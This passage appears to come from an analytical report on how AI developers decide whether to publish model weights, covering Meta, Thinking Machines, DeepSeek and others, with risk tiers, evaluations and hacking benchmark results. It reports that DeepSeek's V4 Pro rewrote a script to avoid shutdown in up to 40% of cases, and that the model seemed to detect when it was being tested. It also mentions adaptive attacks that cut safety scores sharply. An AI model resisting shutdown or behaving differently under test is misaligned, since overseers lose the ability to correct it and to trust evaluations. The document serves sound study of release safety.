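| Harmful answers under general attacks | 25.2% | 0.5% |

The hacking results are less alarming than they look, because version 1.1 succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts at complete, multi-step attacks, compared with 26.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But the table shows that the model became more capable in both areas.

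The model's resistance to tricks did improve. General attacks almost stopped working, and Meta tested the model without the hosted guardrails, so the improvement was in the model itself. This would make a downloaded copy safer in the hands of an ordinary user, but it does much less against people who retrain the model. For the API, Meta also added new safeguards specific to that service and advised developers to put their own controls around the model.

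Thirty-two days after the date of this report, Meta promised to publish the weights of version 1.2. It may already have had encouraging results for that version. If so, it would help to see them, because in July Meta was still relying on hosted safeguards to reduce two risks to moderate.

### What Meta disclosed on October 15

When Meta released Muse Spark Open, it reported "strong safeguards across risk categories measured", in addition to the extra safety training and the thresholds it said the model had met. The announcement contains no safety scores. Meta referred readers to the model card for detailed results and described a full evaluation report as "available soon".

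The full report was therefore unpublished when the weights came out. The announcement also leaves out the facts that an outsider would most want after reading the April report:

- how Meta rated Muse Spark Open before counting safeguards
- whether it retrained the model to make it more dangerous, and what happened
- which thresholds it applied, and whether they were the same as in April
- whether it completed the assessment of new biological agents that it had put off

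Meta dated its first report 20 days after launching Muse Spark, but it could still have withdrawn the service if an outside researcher had found a serious mistake. It gave up that option when it released Muse Spark Open. For example, Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF* offers compressed copies that run on common software, labelled with Meta's licence.

PyTorch explains that the extra training was meant to make the model harder to misuse when it runs without system guardrails. This is real safety work, and a developer that wanted only to give away an old product could have skipped it. But Meta has not said how much of this training it did, and this kind of training happens after the base model is finished. *Deep Ignorance* found that safeguards added at that stage were far easier to undo than the effects of filtering data before training.

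Meta also made the model easy to retrain. On the day of the release, its software for training large models supported fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on Muse Spark Open. This support is legitimate, since customising a model is one of the main reasons to download it, but it makes it hard to argue that retraining is an unlikely threat. Meta also advertised that the whole model runs on two Apple desktop computers, so a person can use it without a hosting company that might notice abuse.

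### How a high-risk model could have passed

Meta had rated versions 1.0 and 1.1 of Muse Spark high-risk before safeguards. If Meta applied its April rules for open weights to Muse Spark Open, the model could have passed in several ways.

- **The underlying model was less dangerous.** Meta might have filtered the training data for version 1.2 more strictly, or trained the dangerous knowledge out of it. It has described only extra safety training, though, and the scores had risen from 1.0 to 1.1.
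- **The refusals survived retraining.** This would be an important research result, since nobody had shown it reliably before. Meta would have every reason to announce it.
- **Meta judged that few attackers could retrain the model.** A model of this size is expensive to retrain, but one capable group would be enough.
- **Meta judged the added risk to be small.** By October people could download stronger Chinese models, so Muse Spark Open may have given attackers little that they did not already have.

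The last of these seems the most likely, and the argument is respectable, but it fits badly with the April text, which excludes general-purpose AI when defining the outcomes Meta wants to prevent. Meta could also have changed the rules, since it had renamed the framework by October. Either way, the decision would have depended less on new safeguards than on what other companies had released.

### Safety findings as the explanation

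Several events fit the claim that safety findings decided what Meta opened and when. Meta rated the original Muse Spark high-risk and kept it closed. It next opened a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, and the model card for *Muse Glimmer 30B* rates its chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. Meta published the larger model later, after giving it extra training. It kept Muse Wonder closed, and *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Wang cited security and performance reasons.

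The timing of the August promise fits less well. Meta announced that version 1.2 had met its thresholds more than two months after publicly promising to release it. A company can make such a promise conditional on good test results, and it may have finished most of the tests by then. But a public promise makes it harder to act on a bad result. OpenAI took the same risk with gpt-oss, though it then postponed the launch.

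The safety explanation is therefore stronger for the April decision to withhold the weights than for the October decision to release them. Meta has documented why it considered the original model too dangerous to release without safeguards, but at the October launch it had not yet explained in comparable detail why a later version was safe without the hosted safeguards.

### Profit as the explanation

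A company that wanted to earn money from its best models would probably have followed much the same schedule, keeping a new model closed and selling access while it was valuable, then publishing the weights once it had something better to sell. Meta opened version 1.2 six weeks after launching 1.3 and three days after introducing Muse Wonder. Under the licence's hosting clause, it could still earn money from version 1.2 after publishing the weights.

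Direct sales are a weaker explanation for withholding the weights in the first months, since outside developers had no paid API for Muse Spark from April to July. The private model still had commercial value to Meta, because it improved Meta AI and kept the company's methods from competitors. Meta may also have wanted to keep the option of selling access later. But it was giving up the goodwill of developers who had built on Llama, and at first it earned no API revenue in return.

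Another difficulty is that Muse Spark Open shares its base model with version 1.3, so publishing it gave competitors a good starting point for imitating a product Meta had launched only six weeks earlier. A company that cared only about protecting sales might have waited until 1.3 was out of date too. It could also have published nothing, since Zuckerberg's promise of open models had no deadline and Muse Glimmer had arguably fulfilled that promise.

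Even so, profit is a plausible motive for nearly every step, including the closed launch, which Wang attributed to safety. A careless developer would also have had good commercial reasons to withhold Muse Spark in April, so Meta's decision to do so is weak evidence of its effort on safety.

### Stronger Chinese models as the explanation

Muse Spark Open scores 39 on an index that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, compiles from many benchmarks. Meta called its release "the most capable US open-weight model to date". Without the word "US", the claim would not hold on this index, because the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 score 45 and 44.

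Competition from GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could have changed Meta's decision for two reasons. Once developers could download something better, private weights were worth less to Meta, and publishing them could win back some influence. The competing models also reduced the marginal risk of a release. A safety-minded company and a purely commercial one would both have become more willing to publish, so the arrival of these models does little to show which motive Meta had.

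The index is also a poor guide to biological risk. It measures general ability, and a model with a lower score can still know more about pathogens. Meta's April tests are a better guide, and they are a problem for any explanation of the October release that depends on rival models. In April, an unnamed open model already scored within one task of Muse Spark in biology and within two in chemistry, and it matched Muse Spark exactly on planning. If equally dangerous open models were enough to justify publication in October, Meta could have made much of the same argument in April but did not.

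Competition probably influenced when Meta opened Muse Spark 1.2, but it can't explain by itself which models Meta kept closed. By November, Artificial Analysis had scored the standard version of Muse Wonder at 44, the same as Kimi K3. If Meta opened models whenever rivals had published something as good, it could have opened Muse Wonder too. Meta may have kept it closed because of specific dangers that the index does not measure, or because it was the company's newest product.

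### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most useful evidence would be Meta's risk rating for Muse Spark Open before safeguards, along with the results of retraining it. If the rating was moderate, or stayed moderate after serious attempts to make the model more dangerous, the safety explanation would look much stronger, because Meta would have withheld a model that failed its test and released one that passed. If the rating was high and fell to moderate only while the model's refusals were intact, the October release would be hard to reconcile with the reason Wang gave in May.

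Meta could also repeat the 44 tasks with Muse Spark Open, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and name the models this time. If the Chinese models clearly led, the results would support a decision based on marginal risk. If Muse Spark Open led despite its lower general score, they would suggest that Meta had discounted a danger it knew how to measure.

Meta's internal dates would help in judging the August promise. Outsiders can see when Meta announced each release, but not when it ran the tests or who had to approve the result. A dated record showing that the safety team could still have cancelled the release after August 10 would be good evidence that the tests mattered. An outside evaluator could confirm this without publishing the rest of the record.

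Meta's next decisions will also be informative, even if it publishes none of this. Muse Spark 1.3 has the same base model as the version people can already download, so opening it would probably add less chemical and biological risk than the October release did. Later training could still have made it much better at hacking, and if so, Meta should be able to show it. Without such a finding, a long delay would look commercially motivated. If Meta instead opens 1.3 as soon as its successor goes on sale, and does the same with Muse Wonder whatever the tests show, its releases will have followed the product cycle more closely than the risk ratings. The best evidence for Wang's explanation would be Meta keeping a model closed because of a published test result, even after it had stopped making money from that model.

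## Release rules that compare a model with its rivals: Thinking Machines and DeepSeek

Meta defined its thresholds by the harm a model could do, so in principle a dangerous model could fail them even if similar models were already available to download. Two other open-weight developers use a relative standard. Thinking Machines released its Inkling models in July 2026 after concluding that they would add no material risk beyond that of existing open models. In December DeepSeek published a policy that sorts its models into tiers by comparing them with competitors' models. Such comparisons are easier to make than forecasts of harm, because a developer can run the same tests on its own model and a competitor's. But a model can pass simply because competitors have released more dangerous ones.

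### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Two weeks after Inkling's launch, Thinking Machines explained that it bases release decisions on two questions. The first is whether the model is safe, which depends on what harmful tasks it can complete, how easily people can get and run it, and what happens if someone removes its guardrails. The second is whether "the ecosystem" is ready, which depends on whether organisations can patch their software early and catch attacks in progress, and whether researchers have built good defensive tools.

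Neither Inkling nor the lighter Inkling-Small was among the most capable models, so the company mostly considered the narrower question of their marginal risk, or how much risk they added beyond that of existing open-weight models.

The company's own tests covered dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking, ordinary misuse, and harmful prompts in text, images and audio across 17 languages. Both models' results were similar to other open-weight models' in every area. Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for breaches of the company's rules for the model, and Handshake AI tested how it treated vulnerable users, including children. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested. The company also ran a fine-tuning study to estimate what the models could do in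 the worst case, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

That conclusion is plausible. Willison quotes the company's statement at launch that Inkling was not the strongest model available, "open or closed". Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) adds that the company used data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training. Some of what Inkling learned therefore came from models anyone could already download.

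The comparison is weakest for Inkling's new combination of features, which had no close equivalent to serve as a baseline. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* describes it as the first open model with about a trillion parameters and a million-token context window to take images, text and audio directly. Thinking Machines recognised the problem and considered whether these features, or the ease of customising the model, would make harmful abilities easier to use. But its multimodal test paired harmful prompts with harmless lookalikes, which mainly shows whether a model refuses the right prompts and shows less about what an attacker could do with images and audio after removing the refusals.

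The decision to release Inkling is almost no evidence of safety effort, because a company with no interest in safety would also have released it. The model was not the strongest, and publishing it was the business plan. The testing is better evidence, because a developer that put little effort into safety would have had little reason to give four outside groups early access or to look for its own model's worst case.

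### Stages that Inkling did not go through

For more dangerous models, Thinking Machines proposes to widen access gradually. A release could begin with hosted access for a limited group, so that people who defend computer systems can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have access. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune the model on the company's computers, and vetted safety researchers could study its internals. The public would get monitored access before the company decided whether to publish the weights.

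Hosted fine-tuning is an unusual stage of release because it gives users much of what they want from open weights. They can train the model on their own data, but the company can monitor their use and end their access. Thinking Machines accepts that this permits more misuse than ordinary hosted access, though less than downloadable weights would.

Neither Inkling model seems to have gone through these stages. According to Axios, Inkling's full weights and hosted fine-tuning were both available at launch on July 15. Thinking Machines only previewed Inkling-Small that day. It said it would release the weights after testing, and had done so by July 31. The wait lasted at most 16 days, and the company has not described giving defenders a head start in that time. Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 is much closer to the proposal.

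If Inkling added no material risk, Thinking Machines had little reason to stage its release and did not break its own rule. But the stages remain untested, and the company admits that it has not settled what evidence would justify moving a model to the next stage or what should pause it. It plans to publish a more detailed framework with stop conditions, while already training more powerful successors. The stop conditions would be much better evidence of investment in safety if the company published them before it had those models' test results rather than after.

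The proposal also suits the company's business. Fortune reports that Thinking Machines is not trying to make money from Inkling itself and earns its revenue from Tinker, its hosted fine-tuning service, whose customers include the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates. Releasing free weights advertises Tinker, but if the company held a stronger model at the hosted fine-tuning stage, customers who wanted to adapt it would have to use Tinker. The motive for a six-month pause at that stage could therefore be caution or profit. Caution would be more plausible if vetted defenders got access well before paying customers.

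### DeepSeek's three tiers

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its internal policy on systemic risk. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that hosted service and open weights need separate approvals, so a model cleared for DeepSeek's website does not automatically qualify for download. DeepSeek also restated its commitment to open weights.

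The procedure starts with four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek tests what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to.

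DeepSeek then determines the model's tier by comparing the model with the strongest downloadable models and the leading models available only through a controlled service.

| Tier | How the model compares | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above that model, but below the leading hosted models | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without service filters, consideration of a staged release, and committee approval |
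| L3 | Level with or above the leading hosted models | Committee approval and a red-line analysis showing an adequate safety margin, documented internally |

DeepSeek sets the tier separately for each risk area. A model that is mediocre at hacking but better at virology than any rival could be L1 in one area and L3 in the other. This is sensible because a general ranking could hide such a model.

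According to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article by the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), DeepSeek must turn off the filters that protect its hosted service when it tests any model it plans to release openly, including L1 models. These tests show how a model behaves when first downloaded, but not after someone trains it to stop refusing. The press accounts of the policy mention no worst-case fine-tuning test.

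The five red lines come from version 2.0 of the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published. The framework defines each red line by where people would use the model, who might cause harm with it, and which abilities would enable them to. The red lines are closer to Meta's thresholds than the tiers are, because each describes a dangerous situation rather than a place in a ranking.

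DeepSeek also records five things about each harm it identifies: the severity, the likelihood, the uncertainty and its sources, the model's marginal contribution, and the cumulative contribution (程, 2026, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*). If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not go ahead with the release. *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that the company may then pause, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability.

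The committee that approves L2 and L3 releases is mostly internal. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes at least seven members from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, with outside experts invited when necessary. Several of these teams have an interest in releasing the model. DeepSeek requires the staff who evaluate models to be independent of those who manage releases, which is a useful precaution if the committee listens to the evaluators.

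Some of this may be a response to regulation. China's trial measures on science and technology ethics review, in force since December 2023, require organisations doing sensitive AI research to set up an ethics committee of at least seven people. DeepSeek's four risk areas also closely match those in the European Union's Code of Practice. A company with little interest in safety could have had legal reasons to adopt both the committee and the risk areas. The separate approval for open weights is harder to explain this way, since DeepSeek could have written one set of rules for all its models.

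The day after publication, Guancha noticed that the file had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, although users had saved copies. DeepSeek may only have been correcting a mistake, and ChinaTechNews still described the policy as current two days after publication. But a company that can take down a policy within a day can probably amend one as easily, so its promises, like those in Meta's framework, do little to bind it.

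### What Concordia AI found in V4 Pro

Eight days before the policy appeared, Concordia AI published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), an evaluation of the August version of DeepSeek's flagship, V4 Pro. It compares the model with the April version and with three competitors: the open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and OpenAI's hosted GPT-5.6 Sol. The evaluators used standard benchmarks and deliberate attacks, and tested the model with and without additional guardrails.

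| Area | Findings for the August version of V4 Pro |
|---|---|
| Hacking | It could help people find and exploit flaws, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
| Biology | It beat human baselines on some tests and could help with laboratory troubleshooting |
| Chemistry | It had substantial knowledge, but was behind the best models tested |
| Manipulation | Its attempts were easier to spot than the April version's, but it avoided harmful persuasion much less reliably than its competitors |
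| Loss of control | It had limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long |

In all five areas, V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models. It would therefore probably have been L1 in each area when compared with the open models available in November. DeepSeek could then have published it after an ordinary assessment, without a red-line analysis or the committee's approval.

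The safeguards were weaker than that rating might suggest. When attackers adapted their prompts to get around refusals, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding guardrails restored between 18.2 and 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology, but the guardrails don't come with the weights. In the test that attracted the most attention, the model rewrote a script to avoid being shut down in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. Such results have little effect on a tier that depends mainly on capability. V4 Pro was less capable than its competitors but more likely to help with harmful persuasion.

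Concordia AI often found signs that the model had detected it was being tested, particularly on the shutdown benchmark, so its behaviour in ordinary use could be better or worse. Still, Blanco (2026) reports in *DeepSeek desactiva su propio apagado en 39% de tests* that a separate test by the Beijing group Fangcun AI produced a similar figure, 39%, for a smaller DeepSeek model.

DeepSeek paid for the evaluation but kept unusually little control over it. It agreed the fee in advance and gave up any right to review, revise or veto the findings, whereas METR had needed OpenAI's approval for its published account of the gpt-oss tests. A company that expected bad results and cared mainly about its image would have had good reason to keep a veto, so giving one up is among the better evidence that DeepSeek was interested in what outsiders would find. The decision also did its image some harm, since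 several headlines were about the shutdown test.

Concordia AI is not a complete outsider, because it helped write the framework from which DeepSeek takes its red lines. But other testers have reached compatible conclusions. The American group FAR.AI had already called V4 Pro's safeguards brittle in high-risk areas (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*).

The evaluation's timing is a more serious limitation. It came out 104 days after the model's release, which *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) dates to August 13, so it could not have affected the decision to publish the weights. Tencent, another Chinese developer, had outside firms test its Hy4 model before release.

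Concordia AI also had only API access to V4 Pro, not access to its internals, so it did not retrain the model to see how dangerous it could become. Its own guide with Z.AI calls for such retraining before any open-weight release. Since V4 Pro's weights are public, Concordia AI or anyone else with enough computing power could still do it.

The evaluation found that V4 Pro became substantially safer between April and August, and that with guardrails it did as well as comparable open-weight models or better. DeepSeek was therefore improving its safeguards before it published its policy, although much of the protection is available only to users of the hosted service.

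### Use restrictions and the MIT licence

DeepSeek's listed safeguards for open weights include licence and acceptable-use terms, which, according to 程, are supposed to cover each type of harm in the policy. That is hard to reconcile with ChinaTechNews's report that DeepSeek publishes its weights mainly under the MIT licence, which restricts no uses.

DeepSeek could reconcile the two in several ways. It might mean the terms of its hosted service, but these do not bind people who run a downloaded copy. It might publish a separate usage policy alongside the MIT licence, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, though the licence would still permit uses the policy discouraged. Or it could return to a restrictive licence like V3's.

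DeepSeek would have grounds to object to misuse only under a new licence, and outsiders could see that change immediately. When it estimates the remaining risk from weights under a plain MIT licence, DeepSeek should assume that the licence does nothing to reduce it.

### How three small steps raise the reference

Suppose researchers ask people with no scientific training to plan dangerous laboratory work, and 20% succeed using the strongest open-weight model available. Three developers then release models one after another. Each compares its model with the strongest one people can already download, and considers an increase of less than five percentage points in the success rate immaterial. These numbers are invented.

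| Model | Success rate | Increase over the last strongest model | Increase over the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20% | | |
| Developer A | 24% | 4 points | 4 points |
| Developer B | 28% | 4 points | 8 points |
| Developer C | 32% | 4 points | 12 points |

Every developer can truthfully report that its release added no material risk, but 320 of 1,000 people who tried would now succeed, up from 200. Developers B and C would both have failed the test if they had compared their models with the starting model.

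Chance variation in test results makes the problem worse. Suppose each developer tests its own model on 200 people and the previous strongest model on another 200. The difference between the two groups would typically vary by about four points by chance, so none of the developers would find a statistically significant increase. A direct comparison of the starting model with developer C's would probably detect the 12-point difference between them, which is almost three times as large. OpenAI's reader survey for GPT-2 had a mild form of this problem.

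This can happen even if every developer is honest. Comparing a model with its rivals is a reasonable way to judge what its release changes today. If developer C withheld its model, attackers could still use developer B's, so the benefit of withholding would be only four points. But developers A and B could have made the same argument, and their releases together created the situation that developer C cites.

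Thinking Machines assessed Inkling against the open models available in July. The weakness of this approach is that any developer making the same kind of assessment now can include Inkling in its baseline. This probably did little harm in Inkling's case, since other open models were already stronger. The rule would matter much more for a successor that took the lead by a small margin.

### Where DeepSeek's red lines help

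DeepSeek's policy deals with part of this problem. Suppose DeepSeek were developer C, with a red line at a success rate of 30%, and the best hosted models were at 45%. Its model, at 32%, would be L2 because it beat the strongest open model but not the hosted ones. DeepSeek would then have to carry out a red-line analysis, which should show that the model is over the line, however small the last increase was.

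This protection works only if DeepSeek is the first to cross the red line. Suppose another company without such a policy released the 32% model, and DeepSeek then had a model at 31%. DeepSeek's model would be L1 because a stronger one was already public, so DeepSeek could publish it after an ordinary assessment even though it was over DeepSeek's own red line. Before the other company's release, the same model would have needed a red-line analysis and the committee's approval.

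This result is mostly defensible for a single release, because attackers would use the 32% model anyway. But a second model may be cheaper to run, easier to retrain or worse at refusing, and it gives attackers another starting point if nobody maintains the first. More importantly, the rule lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone else. DeepSeek could still withhold the 31% model under its general promise not to release a model with unacceptable risk, but no analysis is required, so somebody there would have to raise the issue unprompted.

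The L3 boundary also moves. If the best hosted models improved from 45% to 60%, an open model at 50% would drop from L3 to L2. DeepSeek would no longer have to document a safety margin, even though better hosted models don't make a downloaded one safer. The L2 rules call for a red-line analysis, but as reported they don't specify how far below the line a model must be.

Recording cumulative contribution could reveal the total increase. In the example, DeepSeek would record 12 points alongside the marginal increase of four. It is uncertain whether this would change a decision. The press accounts do not explain whether "cumulative" covers all open models or only DeepSeek's, or when the count starts, and they do not mention a total that would block a release. The records are also internal, so only DeepSeek would notice if the total rose while every release went ahead.

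A fixed reference would work better. DeepSeek could choose the strongest open-weight model of December 2026, test each new release against it and publish the results. This is practical because nobody can withdraw the reference model's weights, so researchers can still run it years later, with better tests if they have them. DeepSeek could also set a limit, such as 10 points above the reference. In the example, developers A and B would meet that limit, but developer C would not.

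Such a limit would put a company that adopted it alone at a competitive disadvantage. After a rival released the 32% model, DeepSeek would have to withhold its own 31% model, with little immediate benefit to safety. Few commercial developers would volunteer for this, so a company that did would give strong evidence of its priorities. An agreement among the main open-weight developers would disadvantage each of them less and prevent more harm, but one developer that stayed out could undermine it.

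### What the rules cost behind the frontier and at it

Both rules require almost nothing of a developer well behind the strongest open models, as Meta's distant thresholds did, because its models pass the comparison whatever it does. The developer still has to test its models. Thinking Machines did so for Inkling, and DeepSeek will have to do some testing for every L1 model, since it has promised tests without service filters. Adopting the comparison is therefore poor evidence of safety effort, but thorough testing is somewhat better evidence.

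The rules become more demanding when a developer is about to take the open-weight lead. DeepSeek could plausibly reach this point soon, because Chinese developers compete closely for that position and the tiers apply to each risk area separately. An L2 rating would mean more analysis, a committee decision and possibly a staged release. These steps would come just when publishing quickly would attract the most attention, which would be inconvenient for a company that only wanted to look careful.

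However, a developer could avoid most of the inconvenience by waiting. If rivals usually take the lead within two months, it can hold its L2 model for two months and publish it as L1. The delay looks responsible and gives defenders a little time, but it doesn't make the model less dangerous. Thinking Machines also expects that a model it holds back may become safer to release later as defences get stronger, which is a much better reason to release it than the arrival of a more dangerous competitor.

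Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling offers less guidance for a model that is ahead of its rivals. If such a model clearly added risk, the company would have to release it in stages or keep it closed, but until it publishes stop conditions, the company can decide for itself what counts as clear. If it withheld the weights, it could rely on hosted fine-tuning and lose relatively little business.

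DeepSeek's L3 rule may require less sacrifice than it appears to, even though it could keep the company's best model closed. A model reaches L3 only when it matches the leading hosted models in some dangerous area, and many such models will also be good enough to compete with them for paying customers. Private weights are worth the most at that point, so even a developer with no interest in safety might welcome a respectable reason not to release them. If DeepSeek someday withholds an L3 model and sells access to it, that alone would be weak evidence of its safety effort. Withholding a model that led only the open-weight field would be more informative, because the company would give up attention and users without having a product that could beat the best hosted services.

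It is also unclear whether DeepSeek would follow its rules under pressure. 刘 doubts that companies will strictly enforce their own safety commitments when these conflict with business interests. There is no public case yet of DeepSeek delaying or cancelling an open release under the policy, though the policy dates only from December 2026.

### What outsiders can check

The advantage of comparative rules over Meta's thresholds is that outsiders can repeat much of the comparison. They can download Inkling, V4 Pro and the strongest competing open models and test them all the same way. They can test the leading hosted models only through an API, where refusals and filters may hide some dangerous abilities. This would make the hosted models look weaker than they are and push an open model into a stricter tier, so the error is on the cautious side. Refusals in the candidate model have the opposite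 effect, and a developer that does not remove them could underestimate its own model's abilities.

| Claim | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| Inkling adds no material risk | They can test and retrain the weights, but "material" has no published definition |
| A DeepSeek model belongs in a certain tier | They can repeat most of the comparison once the weights are public |
| DeepSeek tested a model without service filters | They can repeat the tests on the downloaded weights |
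| An L3 model has an adequate safety margin | Very little, because the record is internal |
| The committee considered the evidence properly | Only the reasons that DeepSeek publishes |
| DeepSeek filtered dangerous training data | Very little, because it discloses little about its data |

Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gave DeepSeek a score of zero on disclosing how it acquires its training data. Researchers can search Evo 2's training data but not DeepSeek's.

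DeepSeek's most important judgments are the hardest for outsiders to see. ChinaTechNews notes that the company relies on experts instead of numerical limits and has not committed to publishing its full analyses of safety margins. An outsider could therefore confirm that a model was L3 but would have to trust the company about why it was safe to release. DeepSeek could let an evaluator read the record and confirm the company's conclusions, on the same terms it gave Concordia AI.

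DeepSeek has promised that each new model card will state that the company assessed the model under the policy, summarise the results, including those of outside evaluations, and give the reasons for publishing. This could make its next release easier to judge. If the card named the tier in each risk area and the models used for comparison, other laboratories could test the rating within days. If it only confirms that an assessment took place, a developer that had done very little could have written the same thing.

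## Comparison cases: flagships closed for business and strong models released at once

DeepSeek's policy could lead it to keep a model private for safety reasons. How much that would reveal about its investment in safety depends on how often companies keep models private for other reasons. Alibaba and the French company Mistral AI, for example, publish many open-weight models but have reserved several of their best ones for paying customers. By contrast, in the summer of 2026 Moonshot AI and Z.AI both published the weights of models close to the best closed ones. If withholding weights showed safety effort, one would expect these two companies to have put little effort into safety.

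### Seven flagships from Alibaba and Mistral

Alibaba gives away many of its Qwen language models but has sold the largest as a service. In April 2025 it released the Qwen3 family, with up to 235 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0. It did not publish the weights of Qwen2.5-Max, launched that January, or Qwen3-Max, launched that September with more than a trillion parameters. This makes commercial sense because the free models attract developers, who can then buy computing and access to the stronger models from Alibaba's cloud business.

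Mistral has changed its release terms from one flagship to the next. It kept the first closed, published the second for research and non-commercial use, and released Large 3 under Apache 2.0. It announced Large 4 in October 2026, but the weights were not yet out on October 17, according to *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026).

| Model | Launch | Weights | How the company offered it |
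|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | Closed | Paid access through Mistral and Microsoft's cloud |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | Published | Free for research, with a separate licence for commercial use |
| Qwen2.5-Max | January 2025 | Closed | Paid access through Alibaba Cloud |
| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | Closed | Paid access, or a private installation for business customers |
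| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Closed | Paid access through Alibaba Cloud |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | Published | Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | Not out by October 17 | Announced with test scores |

Neither company is known to have called any of these models too dangerous to publish. Yet four of the seven stayed closed, and a fifth was released some time after it was announced. The sample is small, and the count depends on which models are considered flagships. Medium 3 is in the table, despite its name, because it was newer and stronger than Large 2. Both companies publish smaller models much more freely.

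Even a rough count limits what an observer can infer from a withheld flagship. Suppose developers with no safety motive keep four flagships in seven private, and an observer starts with a 30% estimate that a company invests seriously in safety. Seeing the company keep its flagship private would raise that estimate to at most about 43%, and only if every serious developer kept its flagship private. If serious developers did so 60% of the time, the estimate would rise only to 31%.

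Which models a company withholds is weak evidence of whether it is worried about misuse or revenue, because the largest model is usually both the most dangerous and the easiest to sell. The two worries would lead to different choices only in unusual cases, for example if a small model did unexpectedly well on a virology test and the company withheld it while publishing a bigger one.

Meta's explanation for keeping Muse Spark closed has the same difficulty. Alibaba also kept Qwen3-Max closed and did not need a safety reason to do so. Unlike Alibaba, Meta published a report on its model's dangers, and an observer should give it credit for that report rather than for withholding the weights.

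Safety would be a poor explanation for the wait for Mistral Large 4. Lambert reports that it scored 38 on the Artificial Analysis index and describes Muse Spark Open, which people could already download, as stronger. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were stronger still. Mistral may not have finished preparing the files.

### How quickly the strongest open models came out

Z.AI's GLM-5.2 is a clearer example of immediate release than Kimi K3 or the later GLM-5.3. Those two are the obvious examples of developers giving away models near the frontier, but neither developer published the weights on launch day.

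| Model | Launch in 2026 | Weights | Reason for the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June 16 | June 16 | No wait |
| Kimi K3 | July 16 | July 27 | No safety reason known |
| GLM-5.3 | August 14 | About two weeks later | Safety tests, because of its hacking ability |

All three were strong models. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI's British counterpart, AISI, estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking, whereas open models were six to ten months behind in 2025.

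Moonshot offered K3 on its own service before releasing the weights. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that the company said at launch that it would release the weights on July 27, and it kept to that date. For the 11 days in between, Moonshot was the only seller of its most capable model.

The wait was useful for safety whatever the reason for it, because government testers could try the hosted model before anyone could download it. In a joint evaluation with the British institute, CAISI (2026) published its first results on July 23, four days before the weights came out. K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the leading American models, which the testers ran without their safeguards:

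- K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%.
- K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 tasks. The best models did so on 20 tasks on average.
- In a simulated company network, K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

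K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the one success shows that K3 could attack small, badly protected systems, but not that it could break into a well-run company.

These results suggest that releasing K3 was reasonable, at least as far as hacking is concerned. They are little evidence that Moonshot made the decision carefully, because it had announced the release date before the testers published anything. If K3 had done as well as the leading closed models, Moonshot would have had four days to change its plans for a release that developers around the world were waiting for.

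### Safety tests that Moonshot and Z.AI published

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card released with the weights, compares the model with its competitors on more than 40 benchmarks and has no section on safety. It mentions refusals only in a note on one of the coding tests, which included some cybersecurity tasks. Moonshot brought them up because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had refused 10 of the 80 tasks, which could have lowered Sol's score.

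Besides the card, Moonshot published a long technical report, and *Kimi K3*, a set of outside notes on the release, includes an evaluation of hacking ability among the results. But a developer that wanted users to know about a model's dangers would normally describe them on the model's download page.

Outsiders did some of the later testing. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, compared Moonshot's filtered hosted version with the downloadable weights, which had no filter. The audit appeared on August 10, two weeks after the weights, so it could help people decide how to use K3 but could not affect its release.

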